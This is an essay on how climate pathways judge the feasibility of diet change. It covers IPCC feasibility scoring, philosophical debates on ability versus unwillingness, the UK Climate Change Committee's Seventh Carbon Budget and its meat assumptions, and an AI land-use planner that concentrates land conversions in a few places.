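The diet threshold is weakly sourced. Brutschin and colleagues' main table attributes it to "Various reports". The IPCC's *Annex III* keeps the same numbers but cites two papers, Grubler and colleagues (2018) and Bajželj and colleagues (2014). The first paper is itself a scenario for limiting warming to 1.5°C with low energy demand, so the limit on how fast diets can plausibly change seems to rest partly on other modellers' assumptions. Brutschin and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is still scarce for some indicators, especially the socio-cultural ones and those for emerging technologies.

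The threshold is also strict. *Societal dynamics of low-carbon lifestyles* (Eker, 2021) gives the share of calories from animal products as 17.2% in a typical meat-eater's diet and 11.7% in a flexitarian diet. Moving from the first to the second between 2020 and 2050 would lower the share by about 1.8 points a decade, enough to raise high concern. Even a move to ordinary healthy-eating guidelines, at 14%, would lower it by nearly 1.1 points a decade. Halving the share from 17.2% would take 86 years at one point a decade and 172 years at half a point. These figures are rough because the indicator measures the share in total food demand, not in one group's diet, but no plausible correction would bring a halving by 2050 under the limit.

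That verdict might be right. Eker points out that red meat provides only 1.8% of the world's calories, and that lowering this to 0.5% would still require billions of people to change what they eat. But a limit on how fast diets can change doesn't show why they can't change faster. The score would be the same whether people couldn't afford other food, didn't know how to cook it, or liked beef.

The psychological theories behind Eker's model separate inability from reluctance. The theory of planned behaviour, for example, distinguishes a person's confidence that she could change her diet from her attitude to changing it and from what she thinks others expect. But no data existed on how that confidence differs between giving up meat and giving up all animal products, so Eker had to give it the same strength in both cases. Modellers who want to separate inability from reluctance may therefore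 lack the data to do so.

### What happens when the scores are combined

The last step is to combine the indicators. In the version that the IPCC describes in IPCC's *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with Long-term Goals*, low concern counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. Analysts then take the geometric mean, first within each dimension and then across dimensions. For n scores this is

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n).

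Brutschin and colleagues chose the geometric mean to make it harder for a good score in one place to compensate for a bad one elsewhere. Annex III goes further and calls it "non-compensatory", while the chapter on pathways calls it "compensatory". The chapter is closer to the truth. The geometric mean penalises a bad score when high numbers are good, as in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which both documents cite as a precedent. Here high numbers are bad, so the geometric mean makes it easier for good scores to compensate for a bad one.

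An invented scenario with one high concern and four low ones scores (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) on the five dimensions. Another, with two medium concerns and three low ones, scores (2, 2, 1, 1, 1). Both have an ordinary average of 1.4. Their geometric means are about 1.25 and 1.32, so the first is rated more feasible even though it depends on something unprecedented. The socio-cultural dimension has seven indicators, so a diet change at the highest level of concern produces a score of only 1.17 if the other six are low.

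Suppose that the single 3 in the first scenario stands for a halving of meat consumption that residents refuse, and that in a third scenario it stands for a way of capturing carbon that nobody has managed to build. The first and third scenarios both score 1.25, but the government's next step is different in each. It can pay engineers to work on carbon capture, though they may fail however hard they try. To change diets it has to ask residents, who could agree next month without any new invention, or could go on refusing for reasons the government ought to respect. The IPCC's three levels, "plausible", "best-case scenario" and "unprecedented", also mix political and technical obstacles, since a best case assumes major political support or a technological breakthrough.

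Public attitudes also affect dimensions that aren't named after them. Brutschin and colleagues put carbon prices under economics because most scenarios report only a global price, while public attitudes to carbon prices depend on local politics and policy design. They acknowledge that these attitudes matter too. Their institutional indicator compares the speed of emission cuts with a region's quality of government. The effectiveness of public services is the part of that quality most closely linked to environmental performance, and they note that it is independent of the type of political regime. An efficient state that rationed meat without consulting the public could therefore raise less institutional concern than an inefficient one that held a vote.

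In the scenarios Brutschin and colleagues tested, which limit warming to 1.5°C, the institutional dimension raised the most concern and the socio-cultural one relatively little. The low socio-cultural concern isn't necessarily good news about public attitudes. The researchers explain that few of the scenarios involve much behaviour change and that many models report too few of the relevant indicators. Only 64 scenarios included at least five of the seven indicators, and the researchers have less confidence in the socio-cultural dimension than in any other.

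Combining the scores can still be reasonable. A minister with a 2030 deadline needs to know whether a plan is likely to happen, and a refusal can be as serious an obstacle as a missing machine. Brutschin and colleagues present their method as a map of concerns rather than a final judgement, and they publish the dimensions separately, with an online tool for changing the thresholds. A planner that reduced the dimensions to one number would lose most of these safeguards.

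Treating opposition only as something to overcome is a more worrying habit. The IPCC chapter describes feasibility concerns as "malleable" and gives carbon taxes as an example, since good design and rebates to households can help dissipate opposition. A rebate might meet the objectors' complaint, so they agree to the tax, or it might just make them too comfortable to protest. The feasibility score would improve equally in both cases, although only the first involves consent.

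### Whether people could if they tried

Brutschin and colleagues define feasibility by society's capacity for change. Residents who can afford lentils and know how to cook them seem to have the capacity to eat less meat, even if they never will. Political philosophers have argued about cases like this for years, mostly to learn whether a theory of justice can demand more than people will ever do.

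David Estlund most firmly denies that unwillingness is an inability. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he accepts that morality cannot require what people are unable to do, but he holds that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed provided she tried and didn't give up. A lecturer who will certainly not dance like a chicken in front of a class is therefore still able to, and it would not even be difficult. Someone who dumps rubbish by the road out of selfishness cannot plead that his selfishness prevents him from taking it home, even if all his neighbours are equally selfish. So a poll in which 90% of residents refuse to eat less meat is no evidence that they can't, and it doesn't refute the claim that they ought to.

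David Wiens replies in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice* (2016), starting from Estlund's own account of ability. When people make a good-faith effort to overcome a lack of motivation and still fail, that lack seems to limit what they can do, and so what justice can demand of them. This is a good objection, but it doesn't cover most residents who tell a pollster that they will not give up beef, because they have never tried. Relapse among people who sincerely tried would be much better evidence of inability than any number of refusals.

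Estlund's argument defends moral demands against the excuse "we won't", but it doesn't establish that any particular demand is justified. If the residents are entitled to decide what they eat, their refusal is not a failing, and showing that they could comply doesn't permit a government to make them.

Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith are more willing to let attitudes count. In *Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration* (2012), which both Brutschin and colleagues and the IPCC cite, they separate hard constraints from soft ones. An outcome that breaks a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, is simply infeasible. Soft constraints, such as economic, institutional and cultural conditions, make success less likely and can change over time. Outcomes that break no hard constraint are feasible to different degrees, depending on how likely the agent is to succeed under the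 soft constraints.

This view is attractive because it explains why a refusal matters without treating it as permanent. People who reject a meat tax today may support one in ten years, and in the meantime a government can try to change the conditions behind their refusal, for example by improving the food in public canteens. Brutschin and colleagues apply this idea when they describe weak institutions as a soft constraint that foreign aid and training could loosen.

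The difficulty is time. The IPCC chapter considers whether the limits of feasibility can move faster than the world uses up its remaining carbon budget. If diets could change by only one point a decade, a taste for meat would be a soft constraint in principle but practically a hard one for any plan that ends in 2050. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith can include the date in the context of the judgement, but that rewards stubbornness, because the longer a group is expected to hold out, the less feasible any demand on it becomes.

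The distinction between hard and soft constraints also fails to separate missing technology from refusal, which a combined score lumps together. A carbon-capture machine that nobody has invented need not break any law of nature, so its absence is a soft constraint, as is the residents' refusal.

Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood offer a test that does separate unwillingness from infeasibility. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), they argue that an action is feasible for someone if she would be reasonably likely to succeed if she tried. Opening a safe by guessing the combination is therefore possible but not feasible, because the chance of success is so small. Reluctance does not make an action less feasible, because the test concerns what would happen if the person did try. Residents who tried to eat half as much meat would mostly succeed, while engineers who tried to build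 the missing machine this year would probably fail.

The best-known problem with tests of this kind predates theirs. Keith Lehrer, in *Cans without Ifs* (1968), imagined a man offered a bowl of red sweets who has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed if he chose to take one, but his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Some people's disgust at unfamiliar food may be a mild version of this. Most of a region's meat-eaters are unlikely to have such an aversion to meatless food, since they already eat many meals without meat.

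A bigger problem for planning is that the test's result depends on who is trying. Suppose 90% of residents would manage to halve their meat consumption if they all tried, but a government that tried to bring this about with a tax would have a 20% chance of success because voters would probably reject the tax. Halving meat consumption is then feasible for the residents but not for the government. A planner that reports only "feasible" or "infeasible" doesn't specify who would be acting, which is what people most need to know in a dispute about consent.

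### Professor Procrastinate

A government's own unwillingness raises a further puzzle, because the government is also the one asking for advice. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter set out the standard case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome because the editor would be left with nothing. If he declines, the editor will find a less suitable reviewer. Let the three outcomes be worth these amounts:

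| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and does not write it | 0 |

Nothing prevents him from writing. He simply would not do it. Should he accept?

Possibilists say the professor should accept, because a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to him over time. He can accept and then write, so the best course is worth 10 and starts with accepting. On their view, his future laziness is his own doing, and he can't use it as an excuse now.

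Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say no. They compare what would actually happen after each choice. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 5, so he ought to decline. They add that he also ought to accept-and-write, because that whole course would be better than any other if he followed it. He can't accept and write without accepting, but they argue that the two verdicts are consistent because they reach the first by comparing accepting with declining and the second by comparing complete courses of action.

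Both views have an embarrassing result. A professor who accepts on the possibilist's advice and then, in character, doesn't write produces the worst outcome on the list. Under actualism, he can escape a duty by being lazy, and the more reliably lazy he is, the less he is obliged to take on. Possibilists can soften their result by saying that he ought to accept and write, but that if he isn't going to write, he ought to decline. This brings the two views closer, but they still disagree about what he ought to do now.

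In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Douglas Portmore makes the answer depend on what the professor's present intentions can bring about. If a firm resolution today would lead him to write the review, he should accept. If any resolution he could form today would have faded by the deadline, accepting and writing is not really one of his present options. This version seems the most useful for an adviser because it draws attention to ways of making a resolution last. For example, the professor could perhaps promise to pay the editor a painful sum for each week of delay. If that made him write the review, but the worry reduced the value of the outcome from 10 to 9, the result would still be much better than declining.

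### Advising a government that will not follow through

Suppose that the region's plan for meat has two steps. This year the government would pay farmers to halve their herds. After the next election it would tax meat and change the menus in public canteens to reduce how much meat people ate. If it took only the first step, residents would buy imported beef from farms with higher emissions. The government has the power to take both steps, but the planner predicts with near certainty that it would drop the second. A modest alternative, improving feed and manure storage, needs no second step.

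| Course of action | Emissions avoided, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Halve herds, then reduce demand | 10 |
| Improve feed and manure storage only | 4 |
| Halve herds, then do nothing about demand | −1 |

A possibilist planner reports the two-step plan as the best, with a score of 10, and recommends paying the farmers now. If ministers take the advice but then don't reduce demand, as the planner predicted, emissions rise by 1 million tonnes, leaving them 5 million tonnes higher than under the modest alternative. The possibilist can reduce this danger by adding that if the government is not going to reduce demand, it should improve feed and manure storage instead.

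An actualist planner recommends the modest alternative, which scores 4, and warns that halving the herds would lead to −1. If it fully follows Jackson and Pargetter, it also reports that completing both steps would score 10 and that the government ought to do so. If it leaves that out, ministers will think that 4 is the best the region can do, and they won't learn that the other 6 million tonnes are lost because of a choice they have not yet made.

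The full versions of both reports contain the same three numbers but list different courses under "recommended", so the dispute between the two schools matters most for a planner that returns a single answer. Such a planner would do less harm as an actualist, at least when its prediction is reliable. When it is not, the planner could weight the outcomes by their probability. But the prediction is about the people reading the report, and they can prove it wrong. Portmore's approach suggests that the planner should look for ways to help them do so, such as passing both steps in a single law that would be hard to repeal. If the concessions needed to pass the law reduced the savings by 1 million tonnes, it would avoid 9 million, and an actualist planner would recommend it over the modest plan.

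All of this assumes that the government itself would break the promise. Under possibilism, people disregard only their own future failings. If the second step would fail because residents would vote the government out and repeal the tax, their refusal is part of the circumstances the government faces, and both schools recommend the modest plan. Because the forecast is −1 in both cases, a planner has to identify whose choice would cause the failure before it can apply either view.

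Sometimes no single party is responsible. In *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund imagines a patient who will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Cutting without stitching would make the death more painful. Both doctors would rather play golf, and both do. Slice has no reason to operate, since Patch won't be there, and Patch has no wound to stitch. If each doctor takes the other's absence as a fact, neither seems to have done anything wrong by staying away, although together they have let a patient die.

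Meat could easily work the same way. Residents oppose changing the canteens and taxing meat because the canteens and shops offer them little worth eating besides meat, and their opposition keeps the government from acting. A planner advising the government would treat the residents' refusal as fixed and recommend better manure storage, while one advising the residents would treat the poor choice of food as fixed and recommend no change. Each recommendation could be correct for its recipient, but neither would include the plan worth 10 that the two groups could carry out together.

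## What happened when the UK's climate adviser built public acceptance into its pathway?

The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee (CCC), an independent body that recommends the UK's carbon budgets, which are legal caps on emissions over five years. To do this, the CCC must regularly decide how much of the public's reluctance to treat as fixed. The government proposes each budget, both Houses of Parliament vote on it, and the government then publishes a plan for meeting it. Ministers may depart from the CCC's advice if they explain why, but they have never done so when setting a budget. In practice the CCC's number becomes law, so the CCC has more reason than most modellers to worry about whether people will do what its pathway assumes.

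In *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (February 2025), the Climate Change Committee recommended capping UK emissions from 2038 to 2042 at a total of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. Under the Committee's pathway, emissions in 2040 would be 87% below their 1990 level. Electric cars, heat pumps and other electrification would deliver 60% of the reduction. Average meat consumption would also fall by 25% by 2040, half the cut in the regional example.

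### Where the 25% came from

For many technologies, the CCC compared costs and chose the cheaper route. It typically did not calculate cost-effectiveness for changes in habits, such as eating less meat or taking the bus, because the costs and savings are spread widely and are hard to measure. It therefore did not arrive at a 25% cut by optimising across alternatives such as 15% or 40%.

The CCC estimated how far people could be expected to change their diets. It first assumed that the British would continue the existing trend of eating less red meat and more white meat. It then added a shift from meat and dairy to lower-carbon foods, based on studies of how people respond to information and to changes in the availability and price of the alternatives. Finally, it checked how the new diet would affect nutrition and different kinds of household, and whether behaviour varied between regions.

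The Climate Change Committee consistently gave more weight to what people do than to their stated intentions and attitudes. That is sensible in a forecast, since people often don't act on good intentions, but it also gives less weight to objections, because they are attitudes. Someone who buys the bean burger because it is cheaper counts as evidence that the shift away from beef is feasible, even if they resent being steered into it.

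CCC chair Nigel Topping later told MPs that its advice on meat followed historical trends. He said the committee saw no potential for a "step function", or sudden jump, so it was "constraining it a bit" to what looked realistic. Predicted acceptance thus entered the pathway as a constraint, much as the regional government's promise to protect the cement works did.

Past trends are a questionable basis for such a limit because they reflect what people did under the policies of the time. If governments have made little effort to change diets, slow change in the past is weak evidence of what a serious effort would achieve. The CCC's additional shift partly corrects for this. Emma Pinchbeck, its chief executive, told MPs that its assumptions about behaviour reflected what had worked in places that had gone as far as possible. The published summary of the evidence supports her claim better for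 transport than for food. It names Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands as leaders in getting people out of cars, but names no leader in getting people to eat less meat.

The pathway's additional shift in diets relies on making other foods easier to choose, but flyers face a higher price. The CCC added the cost of dealing with aviation's emissions to the cost of flying and modelled how many fewer flights people would take. Demand for flights grows by 10% by 2040 in the pathway, compared with 45% if nothing changes.

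### What the citizens' panel discussed

The CCC also convened a citizens' panel, a cross-section of the public that discussed how the pathway would affect households. The panel took the level of meat reduction as given and discussed only what would make it accessible and affordable.

Pinchbeck reported that members generally accepted changes in behaviour, as long as the government made the alternatives attractive, affordable and available. According to Topping, they insisted most strongly on fairness and on making polluters pay when it came to food and flying. They wanted frequent flyers to pay for cleaner aviation, but thought an ordinary family should still be able to afford a foreign holiday every two or three years.

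This is useful information, and the modelling teams behind the diet scenarios described earlier mostly had nothing like it. But a question about how to make a change affordable does not invite anyone to refuse the change. Suppose six of ten members would happily eat a quarter less meat if the alternatives were cheap, and the other four think that the state has no business planning their dinner. Asked what would make the change affordable, all ten could say "cheaper alternatives", and a summary of the discussion would record complete agreement. Members could of course volunteer an objection. They could not alter the 25%. (Whether the agreement of a well-briefed panel can ever stand in for everyone else's is a separate matter.)

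### The hearing of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Topping and Pinchbeck appeared before the Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines environmental policy. The committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2025), has the wrong year in its heading.

Labour MP Barry Gardiner made the sharpest criticism, which concerned aviation. By his figures, the pathway sets aside 13 million tonnes of engineered carbon removal for the industry by 2040, using methods still unproven at that scale. He suspected the CCC had relied on them to leave room for the airport expansion ministers wanted. He said it had offered "what you thought would be acceptable" when its job was to tell the truth and let the government decide to do something else for political reasons.

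The objection applies at least as well to meat, where Topping openly described a constraint based on what seemed realistic. But predicting ministers' decisions is different from predicting the public's behaviour. Ministers, like the regional government, can prove a forecast about themselves wrong by choosing an option they were likely to reject, unless the adviser has already removed it. They do need a forecast of what 70 million other people will eat, because they can't decide that themselves.

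Topping rejected the accusation of "bending with the political wind". The CCC's work, he said, was "less science and more engineering and economics". Cost-minimising models tend to pick the cheapest option and discard the rest, so where a technology was still uncertain the CCC forced its models to keep several. He added that lower demand provides 54% of the emission cuts in the aviation pathway. His response is a good defence against the charge of relying entirely on one technology, but a weaker reply to Gardiner, because keeping several options open for aviation emissions does not show how the CCC decided how much less flying people would accept.

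Earlier in the session Topping had said that the CCC is not asked for political advice, but also that policy has to "land with the citizenry". Pinchbeck tried to explain where the CCC's role ends and Parliament's begins. She said the CCC could recommend only changes it could see were feasible, though Parliament was free to go further. The CCC had set out how costs and savings would fall on different kinds of household so that MPs could take a view, because fairness is partly a political choice.

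Under this division, the adviser judges feasibility and Parliament judges fairness. The 25% doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it appears in the advice as a finding about feasibility but includes a judgement about what people would tolerate, which MPs are at least as well placed to make. The advice has a chapter on contingencies and options to go further, but it contains only one full pathway, so MPs could not compare complete plans with different levels of meat consumption.

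The CCC has a strong reason to forecast cautiously. If it had assumed that people would halve their meat consumption and they had cut it by only a tenth, the government would have had to find the missing reductions elsewhere or break the law. The High Court has already ruled against two delivery plans. Topping also pointed out that the CCC had told the Scottish Government that its targets were unrealistic, which would have been hard to do without a view on what was realistic. These reasons justify using a forecast to set the number, but not to choose which plans Parliament sees.

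### The people who were not briefed

Sammy Wilson, a Democratic Unionist MP sceptical of the whole policy, cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people, a falling share, supported reaching net zero by 2050. He said most of the individual measures did not have majority support. Pinchbeck disagreed, saying that once the CCC talked with members of the public, most of them supported the measures as well as the target.

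Toby Perkins, the Labour MP in the chair, replied that most people had never sat down with Pinchbeck and heard the explanation, and asked where they stood. Pinchbeck thought this was more a question for MPs, who had seen the same polls. She pointed to decades of public support for climate action and then to the market, where a quarter of new cars sold were electric and heat pump installations had risen by 56% in a year.

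Perkins had found a real difficulty, because a forecast of what people will buy in 2040 has to describe shoppers who haven't been briefed, and the panel had been. The panel's views are better evidence of what the public might think if everyone had the time and information, which Parliament cannot assume. The sales figures do describe unbriefed people, but they show acceptance of electric cars and heat pumps, which replace one machine with another that does the same job. Pinchbeck offered no similar figure for food.

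*The Seventh Carbon Budget*, published by MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee in March 2026, accepts the recommended cap as technically credible but criticises the government's reluctance to deal with behaviour. One witness, Shaun Spiers of the think tank Green Alliance, called this reluctance "squeamishness". The MPs wanted ministers to treat behaviour change as a major national task, with someone clearly accountable for it, and to explain their approach in the budget's impact assessment.

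The MPs attribute around a third of the emission cuts in this period to changes in energy use, travel and consumption. Topping and Pinchbeck had attributed only about 22% to lower demand, half of it from behaviour change and half from efficiency. The MPs' list includes switching to electric cars and heat pumps, which the CCC counts mainly as technology. Any estimate of how much the pathway relies on people's agreement therefore depends on whether buying a different car counts as behaviour change.

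The MPs also write that "public consent cannot be assumed" if costs arrive early and fall unevenly while the benefits come later. They are right about the risk, but what they call consent is mostly acceptance. They argue that the government needs it because policies will otherwise fail, and secures it by making policies fair, cheap and convenient. Elsewhere in the chapter they set a higher standard, saying that public engagement should involve people early, discuss trade-offs openly and show how their views shaped the decision. The CCC's panel met only part of this standard on meat, since its members could shape the policies but not the goal.

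### The government keeps the target and drops the diet

On 2 June 2026 the government proposed a budget of 535 million tonnes, as the CCC had advised. Its announcement, *Energy security jobs and investment boost through climate action*, promised a "consumer choice-led approach" rather than telling people what to eat. In its formal reply to the MPs, which the Environmental Audit Committee published on 11 June, the government accepted the level of the budget but rejected or deferred several of their recommendations on detailed delivery plans. BusinessGreen's *Government rejects calls for UK livestock number targets* (2026) reports that in July the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, told MPs her department had "no view whether livestock numbers should increase or decrease".

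Having no view about livestock also carries a risk, because carbon budgets count emissions produced within the UK but not those from making imported goods. If British herds shrank while people kept eating as much beef, the country would repeat the regional government's mistake of replacing local beef with imports, and the fall in UK emissions would officially count as a success.

Some news coverage told the public the opposite of what ministers had decided. On the day of the announcement, the broadcaster GB News ran the headline *Britons told they will have to 'cycle more and eat less meat'*. Evans (2026), in *Q&A*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief, calls similar coverage in right-leaning newspapers misleading and notes that the government put much less emphasis on diets and flights than the CCC had. The confusion is understandable, because when an official body publishes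 only one route to a legal target, its assumptions look like instructions.

Parliament approved the budget later that month. Holder (2026), in *'A decisive moment'*, reports a comfortable majority in the House of Commons, with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens in favour and the Conservatives and Reform UK against. The Climate Change Act had passed by 463 votes to five.

This vote is the closest thing to consent in the episode, because MPs had the authority to decide. But they agreed to a quantity of emissions, and neither approved nor rejected a cut in meat. The Act requires the government to publish its delivery plan after the budget becomes law, so MPs voted before they knew how ministers would meet the budget.

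### What the difference in cost measures

The two routes to the same target have very different estimated costs. The Climate Change Committee (CCC) puts the net cost at about 0.2% of GDP a year. In its March 2026 *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget*, the CCC tested this estimate against other assumptions about factors such as fuel prices and technology costs, and the results ranged from 0% to 0.5%. The government's impact assessment puts the net investment cost at about 1.2%, with a range of 0.8% to 1.6%. In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, the gap of one percentage point is about £30 billion a year.

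Evans reports that the government gives two reasons for the gap. It relies less on changes in diet and flying, so it needs more of the expensive technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It also expects the cost of technology in general to fall more slowly than the CCC does. Evans gives no separate figure for either cause, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from relying less on behaviour change.

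Even a full set of model runs might not produce one. In the table below, 0.2% and 1.2% are the published estimates, and the other two figures are invented.

| Net cost, share of GDP a year | CCC's technology costs | Government's technology costs |
|---|---|---|
| CCC's changes in behaviour | 0.2% | 0.7% (invented) |
| Government's smaller changes | 0.4% (invented) | 1.2% |

Leaving out the changes in behaviour adds 0.2 points with the CCC's technology costs and 0.5 with the government's. The two causes interact because a country that keeps its habits has to buy more carbon removal, so the cost of keeping them depends on the price of removal. Someone who expects technology to be cheap should therefore also expect leaving diets alone to be cheap.

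Flying complicates the comparison further, because the government relied less on restraint there too. In the CCC's pathway, most of the demand for engineered removal comes from aviation, so a good part of the cost of "less behaviour change" may come from more flights.

Some of the gap may also have closed. Recent government analysis assumed that electric cars would never be cheaper to buy than petrol ones, while the CCC expected them to reach the same price by 2028. According to Evans, new electric cars are already cheaper on average. If the government is also too pessimistic about other technologies, its 1.2% figure is too high for reasons unrelated to meat.

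The public had not refused the diet, because the government did not ask. It either predicted that people would dislike being told what to eat or decided that the matter was none of its business, and it planned accordingly. Taxpayers, bill-payers or airline passengers will still have to pay for carbon removal, and they have not agreed to that either.

Ministers could reasonably answer that their route still passes their own cost-benefit test. Even with the higher costs, the impact assessment puts the net benefits at £865 billion over 25 years compared with abandoning net zero, largely because of the climate damage avoided. So the country can apparently afford to leave diets alone, provided the removals work. But the Climate Change Committee notes in *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) that the government's plan for the previous budget, covering 2033 to 2037, depends on a rapid increase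 in engineered removals after 2030 and lacks detail on how this will happen. The MPs had already recommended that removals should supplement emissions cuts and never replace them.

### Honest brokers and map-makers

Gardiner's complaint assumed that advisers supply the facts and politicians make the choices. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued that advisers can choose among several roles. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how they are used. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one course of action. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out a wide enough range of options for decision-makers to choose by their own values. If a visitor asks where to eat, the advocate leads him to a particular restaurant, while the honest broker gives him a guide to all of them.

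Pielke objects to stealth advocates, who narrow the choice while claiming only to report the science, but not to advocates who admit what they are doing. The CCC openly advocates one number, since the law requires it to recommend one. Its position on meat is more awkward, because it narrowed the range to a single level before Parliament saw it and presented that level as what was feasible. Calling this "stealth" would be unfair, because the CCC published its method and Topping described the constraint when asked. But an MP who read only the headline figures would not have known there was a constraint to ask about.

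An honest broker might have shown meat consumption falling by 10%, 25% and 50%, with the cost, policies and carbon removal that each would require. The CCC came closer to this in its previous budget advice, published in 2020, which included several pathways, one of them built on unusually wide public engagement. Topping told the MPs that the CCC had changed its approach because less time is left before 2050, the main technologies are much more certain than they were, and most readers look only at the sector that interests them. The first two reasons are persuasive for electric cars but much less so for diets, where the main uncertainty is what people and governments will choose. The third is a serious practical objection to honest brokers in general, because people who read only one chapter won't benefit from a wide range of options.

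Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-led the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch propose a different model in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). They compare the adviser to a map-maker who charts several routes, shows the costs, side effects and value judgements involved in each, and leaves the choice to politicians and the public. Their view is distinctive because the goal can change too. People often favour a goal until they find out what reaching it involves, and then have good reason to reconsider. So the adviser shows them the routes, listens to their reactions and redraws the map.

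Under this model, the citizens' panel would have seen what eating a quarter less meat saves and what would have to replace it, and then said whether the exchange was worth making. If the panel had said no, the modellers would have recalculated the best route without the cut in meat.

The CCC can't describe every possible pathway, so someone must still decide which ones to leave out. Its advice already runs to more than 400 pages, with another 500 on methods. Because its recommendation normally becomes law, it also can't just list options. But it could recommend a number and still show the main alternatives to the assumptions that people are most likely to dispute.

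Something like the redrawing that Edenhofer and Kowarsch describe took place, but between two institutions. The CCC proposed a pathway that included diet change, and the government rejected it and drew up its own. Because the two used different technology costs, comparing their headline figures does not reveal the cost of leaving out diet change. The impact assessment tested variants with less carbon capture, fewer electric cars and fewer heat pumps, but not one that combined the government's technology costs with the CCC's diets, which would have given Parliament that figure.

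## Whose agreement does an optimised land-use plan leave out?

Eating less meat frees land, and land-use models typically let trees grow back on it. But people already own that land, farm it or graze animals on it, so a land-use plan depends on the agreement of different people than a diet plan does. These people also have more at stake, because a farmer can't keep growing maize in a field that has become a forest, while someone who dislikes a national diet plan can usually keep buying beef.

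### How the Project Resilience planner works

*Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2023; revised journal version 2025) describes an AI planner for land. The team built it for Project Resilience, a non-profit project under the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. For any place on Earth, the planner recommends a new mix of forest, crops and pasture that would release less carbon, or absorb more, without changing too much of the land.

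The planner divides the world into cells a quarter of a degree wide, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. A historical dataset gives the share of each cell under eight types of land. These are primary forest and other primary vegetation, which people have never disturbed; secondary forest and other secondary vegetation, which is growing back; and cities, crops, managed pasture and natural grazing land. BLUE, an existing carbon model, estimates how much carbon each past change of use would eventually release or absorb. BLUE is too slow to test every option in a large search, so the researchers trained a neural network, called the predictor, to imitate it, using about 39 million examples from 1851 to 2011.

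A much smaller network, the prescriptor, proposes the changes. It receives twelve numbers about a cell (the eight shares, the latitude and longitude, the area and the year) and returns new shares for the types of land it may alter. Nobody knows the best answers in advance, so the researchers could not train it on examples of them. They started with 100 prescriptors, ran each on a large sample of cells and gave it two scores, both better when lower:

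E = average predicted emissions per hectare

L = average share of land that changes use

Prescriptors with good combinations of E and L became the parents of the next generation, whose settings were a mix of theirs with small random changes. After 100 generations, the best prescriptors formed a Pareto front, from ones that prescribed almost no change to ones that prescribed forest nearly everywhere. A decision-maker chooses one of these prescriptors.

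The researchers trained one of the original 100 candidates to change nothing and another to turn as much land as possible into secondary forest. The other 98 were random. When the researchers left out the two trained candidates, the search never found the half of the front with small changes, which they consider more realistic. So they had to add by hand the option of leaving the land alone.

### Better on average, with a few very large changes

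Young and colleagues compared their results with a strong rule of thumb that they call the Perfect Heuristic. It converts land to forest, starting with the type of land that saves the most carbon according to a simple linear model, and stops when it has changed 35% of a cell. On average, it changes 19.8% of the land and absorbs 14 tonnes of carbon per hectare. One of the evolved prescriptors does better on both averages, changing 19.7% and absorbing 18 tonnes. But it does better on both measures in only 1 of the 24,204 test samples, each of which is one cell in one year.

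An invented region with five districts of equal size shows how this can happen. Each percentage point of land converted to forest absorbs 2 units of carbon in district A and 0.5 units in any other district.

| | District A | Districts B to E, each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even plan, land changed | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Even plan, carbon absorbed | 40 | 10 | 16 |
| Concentrated plan, land changed | 95% | 0% | 19% |
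| Concentrated plan, carbon absorbed | 190 | 0 | 38 |

On average, the concentrated plan easily beats the even plan on both land use and carbon absorption, but it doesn't beat it on both in any single district. It converts nearly all of district A, taking more land there than the even plan does, and absorbs less carbon in the other four districts. If A refused, the concentrated plan would absorb no carbon, while the even plan would still absorb half of its original total.

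The evolved prescriptor does something similar, with no limit on how much of a single cell it may change. Young and colleagues sum up the lesson as "pick your battles right, and you'll win overall". Its larger changes fall in the American Midwest, around the Gulf of Guinea, in South and Southeast Asia, in continental Europe and on the Pampas of South America. It changes little in the Sahara, Central Asia and other dry regions. Because it mainly turns cropland into forest, it makes the most changes where crops grow well, and these places tend to have many farmers. About a third of the world's people live in South and Southeast Asia. Some farmers in the regions with larger changes hold a registered title, and others farm by custom on land that the state regards as its own. None of the twelve inputs other than the coordinates could distinguish these two groups.

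A person choosing a point on a front drawn from two averages cannot see this concentration. The online demonstration does show individual cells, and users can change the recommendation with sliders. In one British example, the planner suggests changing 28.96% of a cell, mostly by reducing crops and pasture. A cell at that latitude covers roughly 480 square kilometres, so the change would affect about 140 square kilometres. That land is probably divided among many farms, and the person moving the sliders need not own any of them.

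The predictor may also be less reliable for the largest changes. Its average error is only about 0.05 tonnes per hectare, but that was measured on changes that really happened within a single year, and very large ones are rare in the data. Young and colleagues found that the network ranks the main conversions sensibly and usually matches BLUE on whether they release or absorb carbon, but the size of the predicted effect varies between their models. A plan that scores best because of a few drastic changes relies on the predictor where it had the least training data, and those are also the changes that residents are most likely to contest.

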